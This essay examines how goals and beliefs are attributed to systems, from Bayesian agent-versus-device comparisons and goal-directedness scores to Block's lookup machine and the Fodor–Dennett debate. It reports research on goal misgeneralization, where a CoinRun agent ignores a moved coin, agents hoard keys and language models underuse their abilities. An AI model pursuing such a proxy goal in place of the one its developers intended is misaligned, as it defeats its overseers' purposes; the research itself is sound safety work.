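### From a shorter description to odds

A short description can still be false, so we need a reason to treat brevity as evidence. Suppose something moves along a line and takes ten steps towards a lamp on its right. If it steps left or right at random, the probability of those ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it is seeking the lamp and steps towards it 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

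We may have thought of the lamp only after seeing which way the mover went. To allow for this, suppose that the lamp was one of four equally likely targets. The lamp then contributes 0.35 ÷ 4, or about 0.087, to the probability of the steps given that the mover had some target. That alone is 89 times their probability under random motion, so the steps favour a goal by at least 89 to 1. The ratio would be higher if another of the targets also lay to the right.

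The same calculation works in bits. Recording the ten steps as random motion takes ten bits. Describing them by a goal takes two bits to pick out one of four targets and about 1.5 more to record the steps given that target, which saves about 6.5 bits. Each bit saved doubles the odds in favor of the goal, so this saving multiplies them by 89. Brevity counts as evidence here because a description is short when it has few alternatives and makes the data probable.

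However, the mover may have no goal and simply step right 90% of the time. This mechanism also gives the ten steps a probability of 0.35, so more steps towards the lamp won't distinguish it from the goal while the lamp stays on the right. If the lamp is moved to the left and the mover takes ten steps left, the goal again gives a probability of 0.35, but the mechanism gives 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The goal is then about 3.5 billion times better supported than the mechanism. If the mover takes ten steps right instead, the mechanism is better supported by the same factor.

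A sceptic can then suggest that the mover steps towards whichever side is brighter, which fits both sets of steps. We could test this by putting up a wall so that the mover has to take a few steps into the dark before it can reach the lamp. We can only ever calculate the odds of the goal against mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison automatic by including a huge number of mechanisms. They treated every system either as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. If the two are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

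P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Their test system was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as an agent, the triangle could be heading for any of the four balloons. Treated as a device, its move depended on what was in front of it and which way it had last gone. There are 24 combinations of these two inputs and four possible moves for each, which makes over 100 trillion possible devices. Both agents and devices could make errors, and Orseau and colleagues averaged over every possible error rate instead of picking one. In the lamp example, averaging would reduce the odds in favour of a goal from 89 to 1 to about 23 to 1.

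When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path favoured the agent by more than 900 to 1. It once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, and that path still favoured the agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. An inefficient path can be better evidence of a goal than a perfect one if its destination is harder to reach. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, its path overwhelmingly favoured the device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts the wall-follower's path better than any of the four goals, even though we might say that it "wants to avoid walls".

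Two other results show how much the answer depends on which descriptions are compared. In one run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change goals. The calculation favored a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, and then it overwhelmingly favored an agent. In another run, the triangle chose 100 moves at random, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter every time would have predicted those moves better than either the agent or the device descriptions did. A high probability shows only that one description predicts better than the other, and both can predict poorly.

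Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency "relative" because the starting probabilities depend on what the observer knows and can compute. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "turn on the heat below this temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only the goal of winning at go.

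One problem with comparing agents with all possible devices is that a program that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it is itself a device. If the observer gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, as Orseau and colleagues consider doing, the device hypothesis can always include this planning program plus the goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues reduce the problem by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. An interpretationist wouldn't consider the planning program a rival to attributing a goal.

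The averaging is also hard in practice. *Agents and Devices* uses only four goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which uses a similar comparison, approximates the average over goals by randomly sampling ways of behaving. It acknowledges in its appendix that the earlier definition is more elegant.

### Moving the coin

The lamp example has a well-known counterpart in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for doing well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The agent started at the left of each level and received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

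The trained agent reliably reached the coin. An observer would have been equally justified in saying that it wanted the coin or that it wanted to get to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents that had seen randomly placed coins in just 2% of their training levels did far better, so the program was capable of learning to go for the coin.

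"Go to the end" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable and found that the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it. This favours "move right" over "move to the wall". Yet the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was next to the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to those values. Anyone who attributes a goal to the whole program has to decide whether to base it on the part that acts or the part that evaluates.

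They also found an agent that overvalued a means to its reward. It needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it could use only half the keys.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues replicated the coin result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agents learned to reach coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with a moved coin. The baseline was 55.50%, because an agent that simply runs right bumps into the coin in most levels. The small difference may only mean that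 the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes another agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and did turn back for the coin.

The experiment distinguished between two goals, but not between a goal and a mechanism. "Move right" could be a goal that the agent pursues by jumping over whatever is in the way, or it could be the reflex from the lamp example with a few more reflexes for jumping. Langosco and colleagues define their kind of failure using the comparison between agents and devices, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, so they tested it on a small grid. There, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system that kept going to the old position of its goal was an agent, and only 0.07 for a system that got stuck when it started from somewhere new. So the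 comparison can distinguish competently pursuing the wrong goal from not pursuing any, at least where somebody can list all the possible goals.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the question of whether something is an agent with a score for how well a goal predicts it. They call the score maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or its right. We first suppose that the mouse wants the cheese. We then predict its behaviour at every level of competence, from choosing at random to never making a mistake, while assuming as little else as possible. That is where the name comes from, since entropy is a measure of randomness. Finally, we take the level that predicts the mouse best and compare it with random guessing:

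score = average of ln P(choice, given the goal) − ln (1 ÷ number of options)

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a desire to avoid cheese would predict its behaviour just as well.

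The score is in effect the weight of evidence from one choice. Over ten choices, the 80% mouse's scores add up to 1.9, so its behaviour favours the goal over random motion by e to the power of 1.9, or about 7 to 1. The perfect mouse's behaviour favours it by 1024 to 1, the same figure that random motion gave in the lamp example. But if the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that could only turn right would score as highly as one that wanted the cheese.

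In a windy grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues confirmed that the score falls as a system makes more mistakes. It also falls as the goal gets easier, because succeeding at an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. When they enlarged the target area, perfect behaviour scored lower for the goal of reaching it. But the system always went to the nearest part of the target, so it still scored high for the narrower goal of reaching that part.

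The score depends heavily on which goal is measured. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A system might also get a low score because nobody thought to measure the goal it was pursuing. They therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness and a low score as a lack of evidence.

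Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. They say that if a maze contains no cheese, a mouse wandering about is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, or any piece, or to stop being hungry. If a second mouse is added, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They think the score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

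The missing cheese is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, because an empty maze gives us no evidence. Their point about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. But an experimenter could answer some of their questions, such as whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. The coin experiments answered a question of this sort. If no possible experiment could distinguish two descriptions of what the mouse wants, an interpretationist can accept that there is no further fact about which is right.

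### Measures applied to language models

Beliefs and desires are harder to attribute to language models because we know so little about what the models might want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and then work out its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by giving the model a goal and measuring how it pursues that goal.

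Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from being able. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. They defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

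Suppose, with invented numbers, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would average 14 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and its measuring skills would allow 18 cm. The model gains 3 cm over random choices out of a possible 4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities by testing each part of a task separately. The models could measure a simulated block any number of times, but each measurement was unreliable. All eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. No model was fully goal-directed on every task, though the best came close. Telling a model to "really go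 for it" helped but did not close the gap.

These models are now old. More interestingly, they ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The score therefore predicts something about tasks it wasn't calculated from, but it still measures only how strongly a model pursues one assigned goal. As Everitt and colleagues say, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, in which case a model that seems to make little effort to build towers might be strongly pursuing brevity instead.

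In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as "usually go right", which would have helped on some versions and hurt on others.

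They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The model may have acquired something like a desire for keys, as the agent that hoarded keys in the earlier game seemed to. But the instructions explained what keys and doors did, so it may have inferred that the key would matter. In that case it had a false belief rather than an extra desire. An experimenter could test this by telling the model explicitly that the grid had no door. Arghal and colleagues also looked for maps and plans in the model's internal activity, because they think behaviour alone is not enough.

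### Whether past fit carries over to new situations

Shah objected to relying on the intentional stance for this kind of prediction, in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay that recommends Dennett's account to AI safety researchers. The essay advises them to stop debating whether a system really is an agent and to ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one. Shah mostly agreed that this explains our concept of an agent. But people who worry about AI fear that a system will do something new and disastrous. If we call a system an agent because the intentional stance has predicted it well so far, in situations that involved no disaster, Shah asked why we should expect the stance to keep working in one that did. He thought we would need other grounds, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends across many systems, or knowledge of what the training method tends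 to produce.

The coin agent shows that this is a real problem. The hypothesis that it wanted the coin predicted its behavior very well throughout training, then proved false the first time the coin was moved. In a sense the intentional stance did carry over, because "it wants to go right" predicted the agent well in the new levels. But nobody could have told from the training record which of the two desires to attribute to it.

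Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that the problem remains even if we know what a system wants and that it is competent. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average result. It has learned from experience exactly what each treatment does under normal conditions, where the first works for two patients in five and the second for three in five. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who are also taking a drug that improves their blood pressure.

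Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that the system might have. On one, the first treatment would work for one in five of the new patients and the second for four in five. On the other, the first would work for four in five and the second for two in five. The two sets agree about everything that happens under normal conditions, including how often each result goes with each level of blood pressure. We therefore can't tell from the system's record which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

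A system's past behaviour can sometimes show that it won't make a particular choice. In this example, we could be sure the system wouldn't choose the first treatment if two proportions from normal conditions added up to more than 1. One is the proportion of patients on the second treatment who had the better blood pressure and did well. The other is the proportion on the first treatment who had the better blood pressure and did badly. The sum here is only 0.6. It could exceed 1 if most patients already had the better blood pressure, which fits the common-sense idea that a system is easiest to predict in situations like those it has already met.

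One reply to Shah was that we needn't judge an attribution by past behaviour alone, but can also require it to predict what the system does in new situations. The respondent accepted that we would then need assumptions about how the system works, but saw them as adding to the intentional stance rather than replacing it. This doesn't remove Shah's difficulty, because he said the stance couldn't make such predictions, and the reply relies on the assumptions to make them. The reply does fit Dennett's view, on which past successes are only a sample of the pattern, and levels with the coin always on the right are a biased sample.

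A study of simulated pedestrians shows how attributing beliefs and desires can improve prediction when the assumptions behind the attribution are correct. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict which of 24 places a walker was heading for. One network had to estimate what the walker liked and which places the walker believed were open, and it could use the walker's history only through those estimates. It predicted better than networks that had learned nothing explicit about beliefs and desires, but only about as well as a network that learned to estimate the same beliefs and desires and could bypass those estimates when predicting.

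The restricted network's advantage was that the researchers could change an attributed belief and see how the predictions changed. When they altered the network's estimate so that the walker believed a place was closed, the network gave that place a lower probability, "though in a complex way". When they changed what the walker liked, the predicted destinations shifted to match. A record of past walks doesn't directly show what a walker would do in new situations like these. However, the researchers had programmed the walkers to choose destinations based on their likes and their beliefs about what was open, so the network's success shows what we gain by attributing beliefs and desires to something we already know works that way.

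## Whether the inside counts as evidence in chess programs and lookup tables

Unlike Doering and colleagues' simulated walkers, some systems have a mechanism that people understand, but nothing in it matches the belief their behaviour suggests. Dennett describes a well-known example, a chess program, in *A Cure for the Common Code?*.

### A program that brings its queen out early

The designer of a chess program told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett says nothing represented in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit was a by-product of other processes.

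Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that reading a program is not enough to establish which goals it has, because it can create goals while it runs. A chess program might have a rule that, in certain circumstances, sets the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, the running program will set the goal of bringing out the queen, even though nobody wrote that goal into it.

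The habit could also arise without any such goal. Suppose a programmer wants to keep the queen at home. The programmer makes the program consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move on to higher-rated ones only if it finds no acceptable move. But the scoring system, designed for later in the game, gives high scores to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects one piece after another until it reaches the queen. Or the program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, bringing out the queen is really the opponent's goal.

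All these mechanisms could produce the same record against good opponents, but they would lead to different behaviour in other situations. If the program had to start without its queen, the version that favours bringing out its highest-rated piece would bring out a rook. The version with poor tactics would leave its queen on its starting square against a beginner who didn't know how to exploit its mistakes. By looking inside, we can therefore learn how far to trust the designer's remark in new situations, which is the kind of knowledge Shah thought we would need. Even someone who thinks belief is only a pattern in behaviour has this reason to look inside.

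Cummins also considers a program that contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He argues that even this program doesn't believe it should deploy the queen. It carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band carries out "if pulled, stretch", but it doesn't represent the instruction to itself. It does represent the positions of the pieces, and it reasons from them. Cummins thinks a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence, and the instruction is neither.

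He illustrates the difference with people who repair appliances. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert may simply follow the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". The expert is faster, but the novice can also use her belief for tasks the rule doesn't cover, such as making a dangerous appliance safe by unplugging it.

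By this standard, the remark about the queen describes even the program's behaviour poorly. A player who really thought the queen should come out early would avoid blocking it with pawns, prefer openings that freed it, and perhaps reconsider after losing it a few times. The remark predicts only one tendency, so a belief would have little to unite, in Bennett's sense. Dennett himself asks for many reliable predictions, and he could say that the program wants to win without attributing opinions about queens to it.

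Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, suggests that the chess program in Cummins's example has a tacit desire to bring its queen out, because this is a function of its behaviour. But the programmer was trying to keep the queen at home, so bringing it out is a side effect. If side effects counted as desires, a car that broke down would want to make its driver late.

### Fodor's argument from success

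Dennett aimed the example at Fodor, who holds that whenever a person's belief or desire causes anything, something inside the person represents its content. Fodor's slogan in *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Chandler quotes, is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Fodor replies that the queen program is no exception, because thoughts must have explicit representations but the rules that lead from one thought to the next need not. The program never has the thought "better get the queen out", so that thought doesn't cause its moves. It must represent the board, though, because it calculates with those representations.

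Fodor can therefore admit that the designer's remark was useful and still deny that it was literally true. Chandler explains that Fodor compares belief with water. People used to call many different liquids water, until chemists discovered that H₂O was responsible for the properties that mattered. After that, other liquids counted as water only in a loose sense. Similarly, if most explanations by belief succeed because of inner representations, then a system without the right representation has beliefs only in a loose sense.

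The reason to expect such representations is that everyday psychology succeeds so often. Suppose a woman wants to get home and believes that the last bus leaves at eleven, and we predict that she will be at the stop before then. If one of her inner states represents the time of the bus, another represents getting home, and together they cause her to set off, that explains why our prediction comes true. Representationalists think our success with her and everyone else would be very hard to explain without such states.

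Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, describes two further motives for Fodor's view. One is that anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John, which is what we should expect if beliefs, like sentences, have parts that can be rearranged. The other is that people can have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason they act on must be the one that causes the action. Klempner agrees that beliefs cause behaviour but rejects Fodor's inner sentences and takes beliefs to be complicated dispositions to behave.

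The queen program shows that an attribution can succeed without a matching inner state. But that attribution predicted only a single habit, which could easily arise by accident. Thousands of correct predictions about one person, many in situations new to her, are much less likely to be an accident. Fodor's argument therefore depends on how well he rules out explanations that involve neither accident nor matching inner states.

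Dennett offers an explanation of this kind for why the intentional stance works. His easy answer is that evolution has designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. The hard answer would explain how the machinery does this, and in 1981 Dennett thought nobody knew. Natural selection would have favoured any mechanism that made people act sensibly without using too many resources. Our successful predictions are therefore evidence that people have some such mechanism, but weaker evidence that it contains a separate part for each belief.

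However, evolution and Fodor's representations are compatible explanations, because evolution may have made people sensible by giving them representations. Dennett accepts this. He even argues for an inner language, on the grounds that the brain copes with an almost unlimited range of new situations and human language is our only model of a finite system of representation that can do that. He summarises the argument as "what else could it be?" and calls it a good reason to pursue the hypothesis as a matter of scientific tactics. But he adds that every detailed version of the hypothesis so far has run into the same problem of unlimited variety that it was supposed to solve.

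In his later *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) complains that Fodor praises the power of everyday psychology but never shows how that power establishes that inner beliefs are real. At the crucial point, Fodor says only that we don't know how to give beliefs up, so "maybe we had better try to hold on to them". Dennett readily accepts this as a prudential reason. He compares it to the assumption that genes are simple stretches of DNA. Biologists learned a great deal from that assumption, even though the details turned out not to match. Fodor's claim that inner states best explain our success, by contrast, would be evidence if it were correct.

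### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon, in *Connectionism and Eliminativism*, built a small neural network that stores information without any obvious place for separate beliefs. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also got some new sentences right, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales".

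Everything the network had learned was in 73 numbers, which set the strengths of its connections and the biases of its units. Each number affected the network's answers to many sentences, so none belonged to "dogs have fur" in particular. When Ramsey and colleagues trained another network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs", the numbers came out different throughout. Ramsey and colleagues argue that nothing in either network's units and connections could be the belief that dogs have fur, although we could say that both networks believe it.

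Our ordinary idea of belief seems to require more separation than the network allows. When Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler did it, he may be relying on his belief that the train is out of service, his belief that the hotel is closed, or both, so one belief can be idle while he uses the other. The network uses the same connections to answer every question. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric.

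Ramsey, Stich and Garon consider the suggestion that the network's belief is the pattern of activity in its four hidden units, which for "dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73 and 12. They reply that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else. They concede that someone might discover separate representations hidden in such a network, and that this would seriously undermine their argument.

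A further difficulty with taking the network as a model of Clouseau is that it can only judge sentences true or false, so few people would call it a believer anyway. Clouseau can learn that the trains are running and withdraw his accusation while still believing that the hotel is closed. Anything that can do this must be able to change in one respect without changing in the other. It might not need a separate part for each belief, but its workings couldn't be so tangled that they prevented such changes.

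### Block's machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by Ned Block, describes a machine that converses as flexibly as a person but has almost nothing going on inside. Block supposes that a judge exchanges typed sentences with it for an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can only type so fast. A huge team of programmers records every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

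When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for the whole hour, whatever the judge says. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

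Block uses "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, and he says the machine has no mental states. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. The machine has this capacity, so if Block is right that it doesn't think, the view is false.

No one could build the machine. Block uses an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in the hour:

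(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by recording a single reply to each thing the judge might say, so that the number of conversations depended only on the judge's fifty sentences. That would still leave (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, conversations. Even a judge who chose from a hundred remarks at each turn could have 10¹⁰⁰ conversations with the machine.

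Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the recordings might fit inside something the size of a human head.

### Whether the conversation is evidence of belief

Suppose the judge tells the machine that she is afraid of dogs. She attributes to it the belief that she is afraid of dogs, and correctly predicts that it won't recommend a puppy when she says she is lonely. The attribution saves her a great deal of effort, because it sums up what vast numbers of the recordings have in common. By Dennett's test, which is whether a pattern allows a shorter description of the data, this pattern is as real as any in human behaviour.

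But no single state of the machine corresponds to the belief. If the judge had mentioned dogs one remark later, the machine would have used a completely different set of recordings. Neither set mentions puppies, but only because the programmers took care to leave them out of both. A person in the same conversation could learn one fact and use it wherever it mattered.

We can't tell from an hour of sensible replies whether we are talking to a thinker or to Block's machine, because both would produce them. However, we already know that the machine is too large to fit in our universe, so the possibility was negligible before the conversation and remains so afterwards. A judge who finds that attributing beliefs predicts the replies well therefore has good evidence that something is thinking, though it would no longer be good evidence if she looked inside the system and somehow found stored replies.

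Block gives a more realistic example of evidence that disappears in this way. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other. We were right to be impressed before we found out, and Block agrees that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. Block's machine is a problem for people who define belief by behaviour, but not for people who only use behaviour as evidence.

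An interpretationist could insist that the machine has beliefs, since its behaviour fits the pattern so well. Responding to an earlier version of Block's paper in 1978, Dennett instead proposed that an intelligent system must also produce its sensible replies without a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this is a condition on what happens inside, so Dennett has conceded that behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter.

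Block also finds the condition hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation, some version of his machine might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may only postpone it too. He then describes a robot that meets even the stricter requirement. Its computer calculates the path of every particle in your body by solving the same equations over and over, and makes the robot do what you would do. Block believes this robot doesn't think either, but admits he hasn't room to argue for it. This example is less persuasive than the lookup machine. A calculation that follows every particle in your brain also follows whatever in your brain represents dogs or buses, so a representationalist might well find in it the representations that the recordings lack.

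### Peacocke's body controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke, in *Sense and Content* (1983), extended this kind of example from conversation to everything a person does. A body that looks human moves about on Earth, and a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer holds an immense but finite list, which gives what a typical human with any particular history would do in response to any particular stimulation. We could predict the body's behaviour as well as we predict one another's. (In reality it would take at least six minutes to react to anything, because radio signals take about three minutes to cross from Mars even when the planet is closest.)

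The distance between a body and whatever controls it is not a good reason to deny that beliefs are involved. If a person on Mars could see through the body's eyes and move its limbs, our successful predictions would still be evidence of beliefs, but they would be that person's beliefs. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions and thinks about them. So someone who traces the signals to their source may still attribute beliefs, but to a different subject.

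If the body's movements come only from a list, nobody is taking in what happens to the body, and whoever compiled the list did all the thinking in advance. But Block's considered view is that the history of such a system doesn't matter. He says his lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident and nobody had ever thought of its replies. It is unintelligent because it only matches and copies, and the same would be true of Peacocke's computer.

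### What rich behaviour rules out

Dennett admits that his test for belief looks shallow, because it measures only how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour. He replies that passing it still puts a "severe constraint" on what the system can be like inside. Engineers who try to make a device more versatile find that ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words for it to recognise, can make its insides many times more complicated. The brain has somehow solved this problem, since it is compact and fast yet learns new words and theories almost without limit. Anything of similar size that behaved as richly would have to solve it too.

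This is a good answer to Block and Peacocke for real systems. It makes rich behaviour evidence about what is inside a system, since such behaviour practically rules out a list of replies or a bundle of simple reflexes. It also reduces the disagreement between Dennett and the representationalists, who can use behaviour to argue that a system must store information compactly and use it in more than one way.

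Many designs still satisfy the constraint. Stich describes Dennett's example of a person called Mary and two robots that act like her. One robot, Ruth, has inner processes that closely match Mary's. The other, Sally, gets the same results by a quite different method. Dennett says that attributing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well. Sally may differ from Mary only in details like how long she takes to respond and which mistakes she makes.

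### Beliefs of people who reason badly

Stich's main criticism of Dennett also concerns mistakes. Dennett's method relies on what a rational agent ought to believe and do, and Stich thinks Dennett is infatuated with an ideal that people don't live up to. We routinely use beliefs to describe one another's muddles and bad inferences, so a theory of belief that only fits rational agents is incomplete. Stich would keep much of Dennett's notion of an intentional system but drop the ideal of rationality.

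Dennett illustrates the problem with an anecdote about a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Dennett wonders whether anybody could have believed that rabbits are birds, and says it would take "a bit of a story" to persuade us that anyone did.

Dennett replies to Stich that perfect rationality is only the predictor's starting point. We never need to assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, only that they will draw the conclusions relevant to what they are doing. When people are too confused to do even that, he can appeal to his mild realism.

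*Making Sense of Ourselves* discusses a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. The boy might believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents, that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime is worth 12 cents. Further questions might rule some of these out. But the boy may just have slipped, in which case he need not have believed any of them.

This is plausible for a slip, but less convincing for mistakes that people make regularly, because we can predict those by knowing how people tend to go wrong, not by working out what they ought to do. Dennett can assign this knowledge to the design stance, as he did with the Moon illusion. He would then have to admit that some of our everyday success in predicting people comes from familiarity with how human minds are built.

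We couldn't rely on that familiarity with Sally. If we expected her to make Mary's mistakes and she made different ones, that would be evidence that she worked differently inside, but not yet that she lacked beliefs, since we could still predict what she did when she reasoned well.

### Whether an unfamiliar inside counts against belief

Block also thinks it would be wrong to deny that something thinks merely because it works differently from us. He imagines we meet Martians who behave just as people do. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists then discover that human and Martian minds differ the way two engineers' solutions to the same problem might. One engineer might have a machine draw inferences directly from English sentences. Another might have it first translate them into an artificial language, which takes extra work but makes the inferences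 simpler. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this difference that the Martians weren't intelligent.

He can say this and still dismiss the lookup machine because his argument rules out only particular kinds of mechanism. It doesn't require all thinkers to have the same kind. The lookup machine lacks what he calls "richness", though he admits he can't say exactly what that is.

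Unfamiliar internal workings are evidence against belief only if they are more likely in a system without beliefs than in one with them. We have little idea how likely they are in either, because the believers we are surest of are people, who all have the same kind of brain. So an internal difference from us is weak evidence on its own. The difference is strong evidence if it means the system lacks something that belief requires, but the main views of belief disagree about what that is.

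If engineers opened Sally up, a representationalist would want them to find states that stood for particular things and helped cause what she did. One state might represent that the shop shuts at six, and lead her to hurry, phone ahead or warn a friend, depending on what else she believed and wanted. The state wouldn't have to resemble anything in Mary's brain. But if the engineers found no separate states of this kind, as in the network that judged sentences about dogs and fish, a strict representationalist would deny that Sally had beliefs, no matter how she behaved.

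Dennett would accept the tangle as long as it would keep producing the right behaviour in untried situations. For him, the engineers could refute the attribution by showing that Sally's behaviour would soon break down, or that she was relying on a list. Block could also accept the tangle if it was rich enough, but not if Sally was only relaying somebody else's replies. A hard instrumentalist wouldn't expect the engineers to find beliefs, whatever was inside, and would use their report only to learn when the attributions would stop working.

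The engineers might also discover that Mary's brain was the same kind of tangle. Ramsey and colleagues would then conclude that neither Mary nor anyone else had ever had a belief. Block considers a similar possibility, that people turn out to work like his lookup machine, and says he isn't sure what he would conclude. But he notes that if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in people when they think, he would have to admit the machine was intelligent.

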